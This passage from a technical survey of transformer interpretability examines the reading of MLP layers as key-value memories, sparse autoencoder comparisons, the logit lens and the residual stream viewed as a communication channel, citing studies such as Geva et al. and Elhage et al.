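Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace the memory reading to this appendix and work out when the match with attention is exact. Without the ReLU, an MLP is precisely attention without the softmax. But they also note that a linear layer can be written as attention in more than one way. For example, any invertible matrix $M$ gives

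$$W_1 W_2 = (W_1 M)(M^{-1} W_2),$$

so the same function has endlessly many sets of keys and values, and it would make little sense to ask what one particular key means. The ReLU removes most of this freedom. In general, one can then only reorder the neurons, or lengthen a key and shorten its value to match. The non-linearity spoils the exact correspondence with linear attention, but without it there would be no definite keys to study.

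### Persistent memory

Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, took the resemblance further and merged the two sublayers into one. In their "all-attention" layer, each head has the usual keys and values, which it computes from the text, and also $N$ trained pairs that are the same for every text. They called these persistent vectors. Leaving out position encodings, a head's output at position $t$ is

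$$y_t = \sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{tj}\, W_V x_j \;+\; \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_{t,\,T+n}\, u_n,$$

where the $u_n$ are the persistent values and a single softmax makes all $T + N$ weights sum to one. A head at "got" in the umbrella sentence would divide its attention between the eight tokens and, in their larger models, 2,048 stored pairs. There is no separate MLP.

The merged layer worked well. On enwik8, a benchmark of Wikipedia text split into characters, an all-attention model with 114 million parameters reached 0.98 bits per character (lower is better). An ordinary transformer that also learned how far back each head attends got the same score but had 209 million parameters. On text8, a similar benchmark, the large all-attention model was slightly worse than that transformer (1.08 against 1.07). On WikiText-103, a word-level benchmark, it reached a perplexity of 20.6, compared with 24.0 for a Transformer-XL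 of similar size. The Transformer-XL lacked the learned attention spans, so the persistent vectors may not account for the whole gap.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tested variants of the design. Removing the persistent vectors leaves a transformer without MLPs, which performed poorly. Using separate softmaxes for the text and the stored pairs was worse than using one softmax over both. Reserving half of the heads for the text and half for the stored pairs did not work well either, although this variant also had fewer usable parameters. In these experiments, strictly separating reading the context from reading the memory brought no benefit.

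Sukhbaatar and colleagues come very close to the slogan's wording in their introduction, where they write that a transformer layer "gathers information from the context and transforms it". Both verbs describe the layer as a whole. Elsewhere they write of attention "gathering" information and of a "feedforward transformation", so a reader could easily assign one verb to each sublayer. But they wanted to show that one mechanism can do both.

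They proposed that the persistent vectors capture general knowledge about the task, but they supported this with performance scores, not with anything they found in the vectors. What an ordinary MLP stores remained an open question.

### What the keys respond to

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied this question in a trained model. They began with the identity above and conjectured that each key captures a pattern, or a set of patterns, in the input text, and that its value represents the distribution of tokens that follow that pattern. The rest of the paper reports the results of their tests. The title combines the identity, the conjecture and the findings into one unqualified claim, as do many later citations.

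The model was a 16-layer transformer with 247 million parameters, which Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli had trained on the 100 million tokens of WikiText-103. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, for a total of 65,536 keys. Geva and colleagues sampled ten keys per layer, 160 in total. They ran every prefix of every training sentence through the model ("I love dogs" yields "I", "I love" and "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes that most strongly activated each sampled key's neuron. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They labelled patterns as shallow (such as a shared last word) or semantic (such as a shared topic).

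The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes matched at least one of these patterns. For one key in layer 5, 21 of the 25 prefixes ended in "press", as a verb ("It requires players to press") or a noun ("The company receives bad press"). A key in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows that had no obvious wording in common. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more prominent from layer 10 on. Geva and colleagues checked this on 1,600 keys by deleting single tokens from the prefixes. Deleting the last token changed the keys' activations less in the upper layers, as one would expect if those keys depend less on the final word.

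This finding comes from one trained model, and it has two weaknesses. Geva and colleagues did not show the students any prefixes chosen by random keys, so it is unclear how many patterns the students would have found in those. The 25 prefixes that activate a neuron most strongly are also a tiny and unusual sample. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, so the average neuron was active on at least a tenth of all inputs, or roughly ten million prefixes in a training set of this size. A neuron could do something quite different on the millions of inputs that activate it weakly.

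### What the values predict

Geva and colleagues read each value as a prediction by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix and applying softmax. This is the same projection that the logit lens applies to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues then compared the value's top-ranked token with the token that followed the prefix that activated the key most strongly.

In layers 1 to 10, a value's top-ranked word almost never matched the word that followed the prefix that most strongly activated its key. From layer 11 on, agreement rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. Some of the matches look like a lookup. One key in layer 16 responds to the prefix "Sailing from Lorient in October 1805 with one ship of the", and its value ranks "line" highest. "Line" was the next word after 84% of the 50 prefixes that activated that key most strongly.

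The comparison with chance makes 3.5% look more impressive than it is. A random guess picks uniformly among some 270,000 tokens, most of which are rare. A value that always ranked a very common word first would match far more often than that, even if it were unrelated to its key. But agreement on the single top token is a strict test, and the correct next token also tended to rank higher in the upper layers even when it was not first. Geva and colleagues then took the 100 values with the most confident predictions, 97 of which were in the upper layers. For 46 of them, the predicted token was the next token for at least one of the key's 50 strongest prefixes. The second half of the conjecture therefore has some support for a minority of neurons in layers 11 to 16, and almost none in lower layers. Geva and colleagues suggested that the lower layers might represent tokens differently, which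 would make this projection misleading there.

### How memories combine

Unlike an ordinary store, which returns what was put into it, an MLP usually produces a top prediction that matches none of its individual memories. Geva and colleagues tested 4,000 prefixes from the validation set and found that, in every layer, the MLP's top prediction differed from that of every one of its memories in at least 68% of cases. Where some memory did agree with the layer, the token was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time, and the prefix was shorter than five tokens 43% of the time. They suggested that individual neurons may cache very common patterns, while other predictions require many neurons together.

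It takes very little for a layer to predict something that none of its memories predicts. Suppose two values are active, with these scores:

| | "rain" | "wet" | "dry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Value 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Neither value ranks "wet" highest, but their sum does. The 68% therefore shows that the layer combines its memories, but plain addition would be enough to produce that figure.

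The model then adds the MLP's output to the residual stream, which usually has a top prediction already. In the vast majority of cases, that prediction stayed the same. When it changed, it rarely became the token that the MLP ranked highest, and more often became a third token that neither the MLP nor the residual stream had ranked first. Geva and colleagues conjectured that the MLP might "veto" the current top prediction and so let another token replace it.

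### Promoting concepts

Two years later, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, tested that idea and found little support for it. They began with another identity. Let $x$ be the residual stream and $e_w$ the output vector for token $w$. If neuron $r$ adds $c_r v_r$ to the stream, and one leaves out the final normalisation, the probability of $w$ becomes

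$$p(w) \;\propto\; \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(c_r\, e_w \cdot v_r).$$

The weights alone determine $e_w \cdot v_r$, so each value amounts to a fixed ranking of the whole vocabulary. The input determines only $c_r$, which sets how much that ranking contributes.

Annotators looked at the 30 highest-ranked tokens for 160 values from the Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2, and searched for groups of at least four that shared a concept. The top tokens for one value included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and those for another included "which", "whose" and "whom". In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the tokens belonged to such a group, compared with 22.7% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. The study of the keys had no such random baseline. The concepts also turned up in all layers, whereas agreement with the next token had been confined to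 the upper ones. Values seem to favour kinds of words more often than a specific continuation.

The output of a whole MLP was harder to interpret than its parts. Only 19.7% of the output's top tokens in the Wikipedia model and 11.8% in GPT-2 fit a concept, not counting groups of punctuation and very common words.

Geva and colleagues examined the ten strongest neurons in each layer when the top predicted token changed. In a 24-layer GPT-2, a token that became the top prediction and stayed there received an average push of 8.5 from the neuron that promoted it most. Tokens that lost the top position received an average push of 0.1, so they lost it because other tokens overtook them, not because the neurons pushed them down on balance. The exception was the last few layers, where some neurons pushed strongly against the top token.

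In the 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues also tested an intervention. They picked ten values by hand that favoured harmless words and kept their coefficients fixed at 3 while GPT-2 continued prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model's perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. When they picked the ten values by automatic toxicity ratings instead, the share fell only to 52.7%. These values can influence the output in roughly the way their top tokens suggest. But because the experiment forced them on, it doesn't show how much the model relies on them in normal operation.

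### A comparison with sparse autoencoders

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers doubt that neurons are natural units for explaining a model, as they would be if each were a memory with its own content. These researchers instead train sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. A related network, the transcoder, is trained to reproduce an MLP's output with only a few of the transcoder's neurons active at a time. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) asked how much these networks improve on the MLP's own keys and values.

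The table gives some of their results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. For the explanation score, a language model summarises what activates a feature, then uses the summary to predict when the feature activates on new text. Probing accuracy measures how well a simple classifier can read properties such as sentiment from the features. For the last column, a person inspected 50 features of each kind.

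| Features | Explanation score | Probing accuracy | No clear pattern, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 36 |
| MLP neurons, ten strongest only | 0.772 | 0.768 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.782 | 0.846 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 0.854 | 23 |
| Randomly initialised MLP | 0.679 | 0.798 | not rated |

The MLP's own neurons do nearly as well as the sparse autoencoder, but neither does very well. The rater saw no clear pattern in 36 of the 50 neurons, and an untrained MLP did not score much lower. One researcher did all the rating without being told where each feature came from. The rating was not completely blind, however, because the researcher could recognise the plain MLP neurons 86% of the time by the size of their activations.

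The students who found a pattern for every key needed only three matching prefixes out of 25 and could name several patterns per key, whereas Ye and colleagues asked whether a neuron had a clear pattern overall. The models also differ in size, training data and type of MLP. Both results are compatible with neurons that respond to a mixture of things. *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey from January 2026, describes a 2025 hypothesis about why neurons might do this. The hypothesis is that ReLU retrieves less precisely than an exponential function, such as the one inside softmax, and that this encourages a memory to store unrelated facts under the same keys.

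Ye and colleagues also compared the vectors themselves. They found no close counterpart in the transcoder for 41% of the MLP's values, and none in the MLP for 66% of the transcoder's vectors. Two largely different ways of dividing up the same layer can therefore be similarly easy to interpret. So being able to make sense of a neuron's top examples is weak evidence that the model uses that neuron as a unit.

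### A lookup that computes AND

The MLP could do more than look things up even if every neuron had one clear meaning. For example, a neuron might read two features that attention heads have already brought to the residual stream at "got". Feature $a$ is 1 if someone has forgotten something, and feature $b$ is 1 if an umbrella is involved. With the key $(1, 1)$ and a bias of $-1$, the neuron has the coefficient $c = \operatorname{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$.

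| Input $(a, b)$ | $a + b - 1$ | Coefficient $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | −1 | 0 |

If the neuron's value favours "wet", the neuron adds that value only when the text says someone has forgotten an umbrella. One can describe this as a lookup, in which the input matches a key and the memory returns "wet", or as a logical AND followed by a conclusion. Both descriptions fit the same arithmetic, so the formula gives no reason to prefer either one.

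A purely linear map cannot give a non-zero output only when features $a$ and $b$ are both present. If it gives 0 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), it must also give 0 for their sum, (1, 1). The same limit applies to a head with a fixed attention pattern. A ReLU neuron needs a bias to do this, although formulas in this literature usually omit the bias to save space. Without one, a neuron that outputs 0 on (1, 0) and (0, 1) must have two key entries that are zero or negative, so it also outputs 0 on (1, 1). Models without biases can get the same effect from a component of the residual stream that is always present. Gated MLPs can instead multiply two readings of the input. If one reading picks out $a$ and the other picks out $b$, their product is non-zero only when both features are present.

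With two neurons, the idea of retrieval becomes even more strained. Give them the same key, $(1, 1)$, but no bias for one and a bias of $-1$ for the other, and give them the values $v$ and $-2v$. The output is

$$\big[\operatorname{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\operatorname{ReLU}(a+b-1)\big]\, v,$$

which is $v$ when exactly one feature is present and zero when both are. For the input (1, 1) both memories respond, and the correct answer is that they cancel. Neither of them contains that answer.

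Some of the patterns the students described look like conjunctions. For one key in layer 6, the prefixes were about the military and also ended in "base" or "bases". The neuron could be computing an AND, or it could be adding up evidence from the topic and the last word, and responding a little to each on its own. Telling these apart would require measuring the neuron on a sentence about baseball that ends in "base", and on military sentences that end in other words. The 25 strongest examples can't distinguish them, because both kinds of neuron respond most when the topic and the word occur together.

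### Retrieval and transformation

The memory reading is therefore in tension with the slogan. In the two formulas from 2017, attention and the MLP both compute a weighted sum of values, but attention takes the values from other positions in the text and the MLP takes them from its parameters. If fetching a value counts as moving information, then the MLP also moves information, from its parameters into the residual stream. If weighting and adding values counts as transforming information, then attention also transforms it. Either way, only attention moves information between positions, because the MLP's stored values don't belong to any position in the text.

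Recall also does not obviously transform anything. A memory that responds to "umbrella" adds a vector to the residual stream and leaves the existing contents in place. The computation claim covers this case only because its usual wording counts the recall of stored facts as processing. Geva and colleagues noticed a related difficulty in their first paper, which people cite for the memory reading. The model seemed to represent tokens differently in lower and upper layers, but they argued that one would expect the representation to stay the same throughout if MLPs only looked up values and added them. They suggested that the change might come from the interplay between feed-forward and attention layers.

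The AND example suggests how to reconcile the two descriptions. The values are fixed, and adding them is a kind of recall. Computing the coefficients is a non-linear operation on whatever the residual stream contains, and it can combine facts that were not stored together. How much of a given MLP's work is recall and how much is computation is an empirical question. An MLP with a separate neuron for every combination in its training data would be a lookup table and would fail on new combinations, while one whose neurons also handled new combinations would be computing something general. The 2020 experiments used training examples to identify patterns, so they were not designed to detect this difference.

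Irie and colleagues add a complication, because their main result extends the idea of memory well beyond MLPs. Gradient descent changes a weight matrix by adding, for each training input $x_t$, the product of an error signal $e_t$ and that input. The output of any linear layer trained this way is therefore

$$Wx = W_0 x + \sum_t (x_t \cdot x)\, e_t,$$

where $W_0$ is the matrix before training. The inputs seen in training act as keys and the error signals as values. This is an exact identity, and it holds for the query, key, value and output matrices of attention as much as for those of an MLP. In this sense every trained matrix is a memory of its whole training history, so being a memory cannot be what distinguishes MLPs.

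This is memory only in a weak sense, though. When Irie and colleagues trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing, its accuracy on the digits fell from 97% to 45%, although every digit example was still in the sum. Images of digits also activated the clothing examples, which outweighed the right digit examples. An example's presence in the sum doesn't guarantee that the network can use it, and only experiments on the trained network can show whether it can.

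Some engineers now treat the MLP literally as a memory. *Locas* (2026) describes it as a soft lookup table and, on that basis, adds new key-value pairs while a model is running. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) cites the key-value reading as a reason to replace the MLP with an explicit memory block. *MemoryLLM* (2026) is more critical of the earlier studies. It objects that the vector used to query the memory depends heavily on context and is hard to interpret, and that finding patterns by hand is laborious. The dependence on context also matters for the slogan, because what the memory returns depends partly on what the attention heads delivered.

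Yang (2026), in *More Than Memory*, tested whether MLPs behave like passive stores when the answer to a question is somewhere in a long text. In four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, Yang multiplied the output of one MLP at a time by a factor between 0 and 2 and measured how far the correct answer's score exceeded that of the best wrong answer. Weakening the MLP helped in many layers, whereas Yang reasoned that it should mostly do harm if MLPs only supplied useful stored information. The final MLP worked against the correct answer in 7 of 8 combinations of model and task, which fits the strong negative pushes that Geva and colleagues had seen in the last layers of GPT-2. About 60% of layers changed their role depending on whether the question repeated the wording of the text or paraphrased it.

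This is evidence against the idea that MLPs harmlessly supply facts. It does not show that the MLPs were computing rather than recalling, because either process can help or hurt the model's performance. In Yang's tasks the answer was in the text, and an MLP that recalled what usually follows such a question in the training data would push the model away from that answer. The size of this effect would also vary with the wording, since different wordings produce different queries.

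## The residual stream as a communication channel

Heads and MLPs can build on one another's results because they all add their outputs to one running vector per position. Researchers adopted this additive design in 2015 to make deep networks easier to train. Five or six years later, others began to treat the running vector as the natural starting point for explaining transformers. They interpreted it first as a draft of the model's prediction and then as a communication channel between layers.

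### An aid to training

By 2015, researchers knew that adding layers to a network could raise its error even on the training data. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, responded by giving each layer gates that control how much of its input it changes. If $H(x)$ is the layer's usual output and $T(x)$ holds numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer also computes from $x$, the new output is

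$$y = T(x) \odot H(x) + \big(1 - T(x)\big) \odot x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. They called $T$ the transform gate and $1 - T$ the carry gate. The contrast between carrying and transforming is therefore older than the transformer, but here every layer does both, and "carrying" takes a vector to the next layer, not to another position in a text.

A highway network with 100 layers fitted a set of handwritten digits about as well as a plain network with 10, whereas plain networks got much worse with depth. In the trained networks, most entries of the vector stayed constant over many layers. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that the gates helped with training and also served to "route information".

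He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, dropped the gates and added each block's output to its input, $y = x + F(x)$. They did this to make deep networks easier to train. A 34-layer network can match an 18-layer one if the extra layers copy their input, yet their plain 34-layer network had a higher error on ImageNet (28.5% against 27.9%) and also did worse on the training images. They suspected that it is hard to train a stack of non-linear layers to copy its input, but easy to push $F$ towards zero. When each block's input was added to its output, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%.

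This design still applied a ReLU after each addition, so each block also altered what came through the shortcut. A few months later, the same team moved the non-linearity to the start of $F$. As He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, pointed out, a stack of such blocks unrolls into a sum:

$$x_L = x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F_i(x_i).$$

"Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks" also tested other operations on the shortcut. A learned linear map raised the error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, from 6.6% to 12.2%, even though training could have turned that map into a plain copy. The unmodified shortcut therefore helps by making good weights easier to find, not by letting the network represent more functions.

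The first transformers had such shortcuts, but they normalised the vector after every addition, which rescaled everything that earlier layers had added. GPT-2 and most later models normalise only the copy that a head or MLP takes as its input. The sum is then exact. If $o_i^{h,\ell}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ at position $i$, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the MLP, the residual stream after $L$ layers is

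$$x_i^{(L)} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Big( \sum_h o_i^{h,\ell} + m_i^{\ell} \Big).$$

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, examined what this vector looks like partway through the network. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, 1,600 numbers per vector and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It uses a single matrix $W$ both to embed tokens and to turn the last vector into scores. The logit lens applies that last step early, to the vector after any layer $\ell$:

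$$p^{(\ell)} = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W \hat{x}^{(\ell)}\big).$$

nostalgebraist ran the model on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The first few layers often produced nonsense, or words that merely had the right part of speech. Better guesses followed, and the top candidates were usually in place by the middle of the network. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the guess "million" gave way to a comma, although the text continues with "billion". nostalgebraist concluded that the model quickly turns its input into a rough prediction and then refines it layer by layer, a picture that Geva and colleagues also adopted in their work on MLPs.

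In the post, nostalgebraist first concluded that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once, because the distribution after one layer already looked more like the final output than like the input token. Commenters pointed out that KL divergence, the measure of difference used, gives different values depending on which distribution comes first. When nostalgebraist compared the layers with the input instead, the early change was much smaller. Later layers often ranked the input token in the hundreds or thousands, which is still high in a vocabulary of 50,257. Some words remained especially visible. In a text that used "plasma" twice, the first "plasma" could still be seen at its own position, and the model predicted the second one correctly, though only in its very last layers.

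The additive design does not guarantee that the lens will work. A network could compute the same function while every layer rotated the vector into new coordinates, and the lens would then show gibberish. nostalgebraist suggested that shortcuts make it easy for layers to keep the same coordinates, and that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few large ones. Whether the lens works therefore has to be tested on trained models, and it fails on some. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) reports that it did not give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper's tuned lens adds a correction trained separately for each layer, and with it the predictions improved smoothly from layer to layer. But because the correction is trained to match the model's final output, a good result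 shows that a prediction can be extracted from a layer. It does not show that the layer already holds the prediction in a form the model uses.

*Gears-Level Mental Models of Transformer Interpretability* (2022) distinguishes a weak version of this view, that the stream contains an emerging prediction, from a strong one, that the stream is the prediction. As weak evidence for the strong version, it reports an analysis of about 200 GPT-2 examples. In each, a single direction accounted for roughly 88% of the variation across layers, and that direction decoded to the final prediction about 77% of the time. However, a few long vectors from the last layers could dominate such a calculation. Under the weak version, the stream can contain much besides the prediction, and nostalgebraist had also cautioned that the lens shows only part of what is there.

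### Reading, writing and virtual weights

Elhage and colleagues built on the same additive structure but preferred to study the stream's parts and how they connect. Because the stream is only a sum, they decided it "isn't actually the fundamental object to study". In their terms, a component reads from the stream when it multiplies the stream by an input matrix, and writes to it when it adds its output. They called it the "residual stream" rather than the usual "embedding" partly because they believed the vector at one position often holds information about other tokens.

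This way of writing the model reveals connections between layers that are far apart. Suppose an early MLP neuron has the value $v_s$ and the coefficient $c_s$, and a later one has the key $k_r$. The early neuron adds $c_s v_s$ to the stream. That vector remains a term in the sum, so when the later neuron multiplies the sum by its key, its input includes

$$(k_r \cdot v_s)\, c_s.$$

The number $k_r \cdot v_s$ acts like the weight of a wire between the two neurons. If $v_s = (0, 2, 0)$ and $k_r = (1, 3, 0)$, the weight is 6. For a neuron with the key $(4, 0, 1)$ it is 0, and that neuron receives nothing directly from the first. Elhage and colleagues call these numbers virtual weights. For all pairs of neurons in two MLPs, they form the matrix

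$$W_{\text{in}}^{\text{late}}\, W_{\text{out}}^{\text{early}},$$

and the same construction works for attention heads if one uses their query, key or value matrices as the input side.

Layer normalisation complicates this a little. It subtracts the vector's average, divides by the spread of its entries, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Everything except the division is a fixed operation that can be merged into the neighbouring weights. The division scales every term a layer reads at one position by the same factor, but that factor depends on the whole vector. Virtual weights are therefore exact only up to a scale that changes with the text, and paths that pass through different normalisation steps are hard to compare.

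They also cover only the direct connection between two components. John Hewitt's *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that adding a vector $v$ to the stream at one layer doesn't simply change the final vector by $v$, because every later head and MLP receives a different input and responds non-linearly. Hewitt adds that a network without shortcuts is "linear" in the same sense, because its last vector is a sum of all the layers' outputs in which the last has weight 1 and the others have weight 0. Additivity in this sense is therefore a weak requirement. The zeros still matter, because without shortcuts an early layer can influence a late one only through the layers in between, whereas in a transformer it also has a direct connection.

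Hewitt concludes that researchers should judge methods such as the logit lens by their results, because the architecture doesn't guarantee that they work. The logit lens's failures on BLOOM and GPT-Neo support that advice.

### Subspaces and bandwidth

The algebra of the sum and the virtual weights would hold just as exactly in a model with random weights. The words "channel", "memory" and "bandwidth" go beyond that algebra by suggesting that trained components use the stream to pass usable information to each other and that space in it is scarce.

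The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a head typically works with 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore write to subspaces, or sets of directions, that don't overlap, and a later component can read one and ignore the other. Elhage and colleagues observed that in models with wide streams, the token embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the dimensions. They inferred that most dimensions are free for other uses. This observation depends on training, but it shows only where the embeddings are, not what the layers do with the remaining space.

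"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" argues that the residual stream's dimensions must be in high demand. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 MLPs with $4d$ neurons each have already written to a stream of only $d$ dimensions, or 100 neurons per dimension. Even if only a tenth of the neurons were active, the low end of what Geva and colleagues measured, there would be ten active neurons per dimension. But these figures count neurons individually, and neurons that often fire together or write similar vectors need less space than the count suggests.

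*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) looked for such channels in the smallest GPT-2, using the prompt "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that certain heads make a later head attend less to "John", so that it copies "Mary" instead. Elhage and colleagues had proposed a composition score for such connections, which compares the size of the product of two components' matrices with the sizes of the matrices themselves. In GPT-2 this score was mostly noise, and pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

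The connections became visible when Merullo and colleagues split each head's matrix into 64 parts, each writing along a single direction. One part scored five standard deviations above the average for its head. Deleting a head's highest-scoring part usually weakened the later head's preference for "Mary" by 7% to 14%, but had little effect for one of the four heads. The team found similar narrow channels for signals that enter a later head's values, but not for those that enter its keys. So at least some heads in a trained model communicate through small subspaces, though the additive structure alone doesn't imply this.

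In the same study, the model had trouble recalling an item from a long list. Merullo and colleagues traced part of the problem to a three-dimensional subspace that encodes each item's position and became crowded when there were many items. Intervening on the mechanism often raised accuracy by more than 20%. This is the most direct support for the bandwidth metaphor among these studies, although it concerns one subspace and one artificial task.

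### Coordinates without a meaning

Elhage and colleagues also concluded from the algebra that the stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect that the 300th number in the vector, for example, has a meaning of its own. MLP neuron activations can't be rotated freely in this way because of their non-linearity.

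Trained models do favour individual coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes. They provisionally attributed this to the Adam optimiser, the usual method for updating weights during training, because it scales the updates for each dimension separately. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* supports this explanation with a controlled comparison, in which a language model trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam had no privileged basis.

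The argument from rotation was correct about the function that a given set of weights computes, but wrong as a prediction of which weights training would find. Similarly, the slogan's claim about positions holds for any weights, while the rest of the slogan depends on which weights training finds.

### Deleting what earlier layers wrote

If dimensions are scarce, a model might benefit from clearing out information it no longer needs. Elhage and colleagues reported hints of this "memory management". Some MLP neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so when a neuron detects a direction in the stream, it subtracts that direction. Some heads attend mostly to their own position and have OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues, which could have a similar effect. They noted that these components might delete information only under certain conditions. Nelson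 Elhage's discovery of the neurons helped inspire the channel picture, so the neurons are not independent confirmation of it.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, tested the idea in a four-layer model. To measure how much of a head's output $b$ is still present in a later stream $a$, they used

$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2},$$

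which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if none of it remains. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer and then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of the third. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the output. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted the first head's output from the input that those six heads used to compute their values, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The six heads were therefore responding to what the first head had written.

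This is causal evidence of deletion, though only for a single head in a small model. Whether the deletion freed any space is less clear. The team chose four tokens that the first head seemed to promote, such as "bottom" after "either on the top or on the". The head's apparent contribution barely changed when its input came from unrelated text. A vector that is nearly the same for every text carries little information, so removing it might free very little space. The result also shows that decoding a component's output isn't enough to judge its effect, since later components may cancel that output.

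Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, followed up the observation about neurons by comparing the directions each neuron reads with the direction it writes in 12 models with gated MLPs. In all 12, the typical neuron in the early-middle layers wrote in a direction somewhat similar to one it read, and the balance shifted to opposite directions only towards the last layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of the neurons wrote clearly along or clearly against a direction they read. More than 80% of these were of a type that strengthens a direction when a second condition holds.

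Two random directions in such a large space would be almost perpendicular, so this pattern is a product of training. It suggests that many more neurons add to what is already there than delete from it. The match between input and output was almost never exact, and Gerstner and Schütze suggest that these neurons add related information, as when a neuron detects "Ireland" and writes "Dublin". They inferred this from the weights and have not yet tested it by switching neurons off.

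### Where the processing happens

Elhage and colleagues call the stream a communication channel because "it doesn't do any processing itself and all layers communicate through it". If the stream only carries what the components write, all the processing must happen in the components, which is one of the slogan's premises. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) instead calls the stream "a central computational structure", though the work it ascribes to the stream is accumulating and passing on information.

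Whether the residual stream processes information depends partly on whether addition counts as processing. Two MLP values can together make "wet" the top prediction when neither does so alone, and they are added in the stream. But each component determines what it adds, and the stream applies no learned function of its own, so it is reasonable to say that the stream itself does no processing.

Describing the residual stream as a communication channel doesn't establish how processing is divided between attention heads and MLPs. Both read from the stream with a matrix and write to it by addition, so the description would be equally true of a model in which the heads did all the processing, or one in which the MLPs did.

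MLPs can also communicate through the residual stream without attention. Elhage and colleagues expand the input of a later MLP neuron into terms that pass through attention heads and a direct term from an earlier MLP at the same position, which does not. For example, an MLP in layer 3 could write something like "keeps off rain" at "umbrella", and an MLP in layer 10 could read it there without any head moving it.

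"Moving information" can therefore mean carrying it between layers or between positions. Residual connections carry it between layers, and heads and MLPs both read from and write to the residual stream. Only heads can move it between positions. The slogan is about movement between positions, so viewing the residual stream as a communication channel cannot support it alone. Elhage and colleagues needed a separate argument about what a head does with the vectors it takes from other positions.

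## Attention heads as information movement in the transformer circuits framework

In a short passage entitled "Attention Heads as Information Movement", published in December 2021, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued that moving information is what attention heads fundamentally do. They wanted to reverse-engineer transformers, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. To keep the task manageable, they studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs. The passage presents the claim together with an exact piece of algebra, but support for the claim has to come from what the team found in trained heads.

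### From three steps to one formula

The usual description of a head has three steps. Leaving out biases and normalisation, they are

$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad h(x)_i = W_O\, r_i.$$

The head turns the vector at each position into a shorter value vector, averages the value vectors using the attention pattern, and maps the average back to the full width of the residual stream. Each weight $A_{ij}$ is a single number, so it can move past the matrices:

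$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j.$$

To write this for all positions at once, put the vectors in a table $x$ with one row per position. The notation $A \otimes W$ means "mix the rows using $A$, and apply $W$ to each row's vector", which in ordinary matrix terms is $A\,x\,W^\top$. Two such operations combine side by side, so that $(A \otimes W)(B \otimes U) = AB \otimes WU$. With $\mathrm{Id}$ for the identity matrix, the three steps become

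$$h(x) = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_O)(A \otimes \mathrm{Id})(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_V)\, x = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\, x.$$

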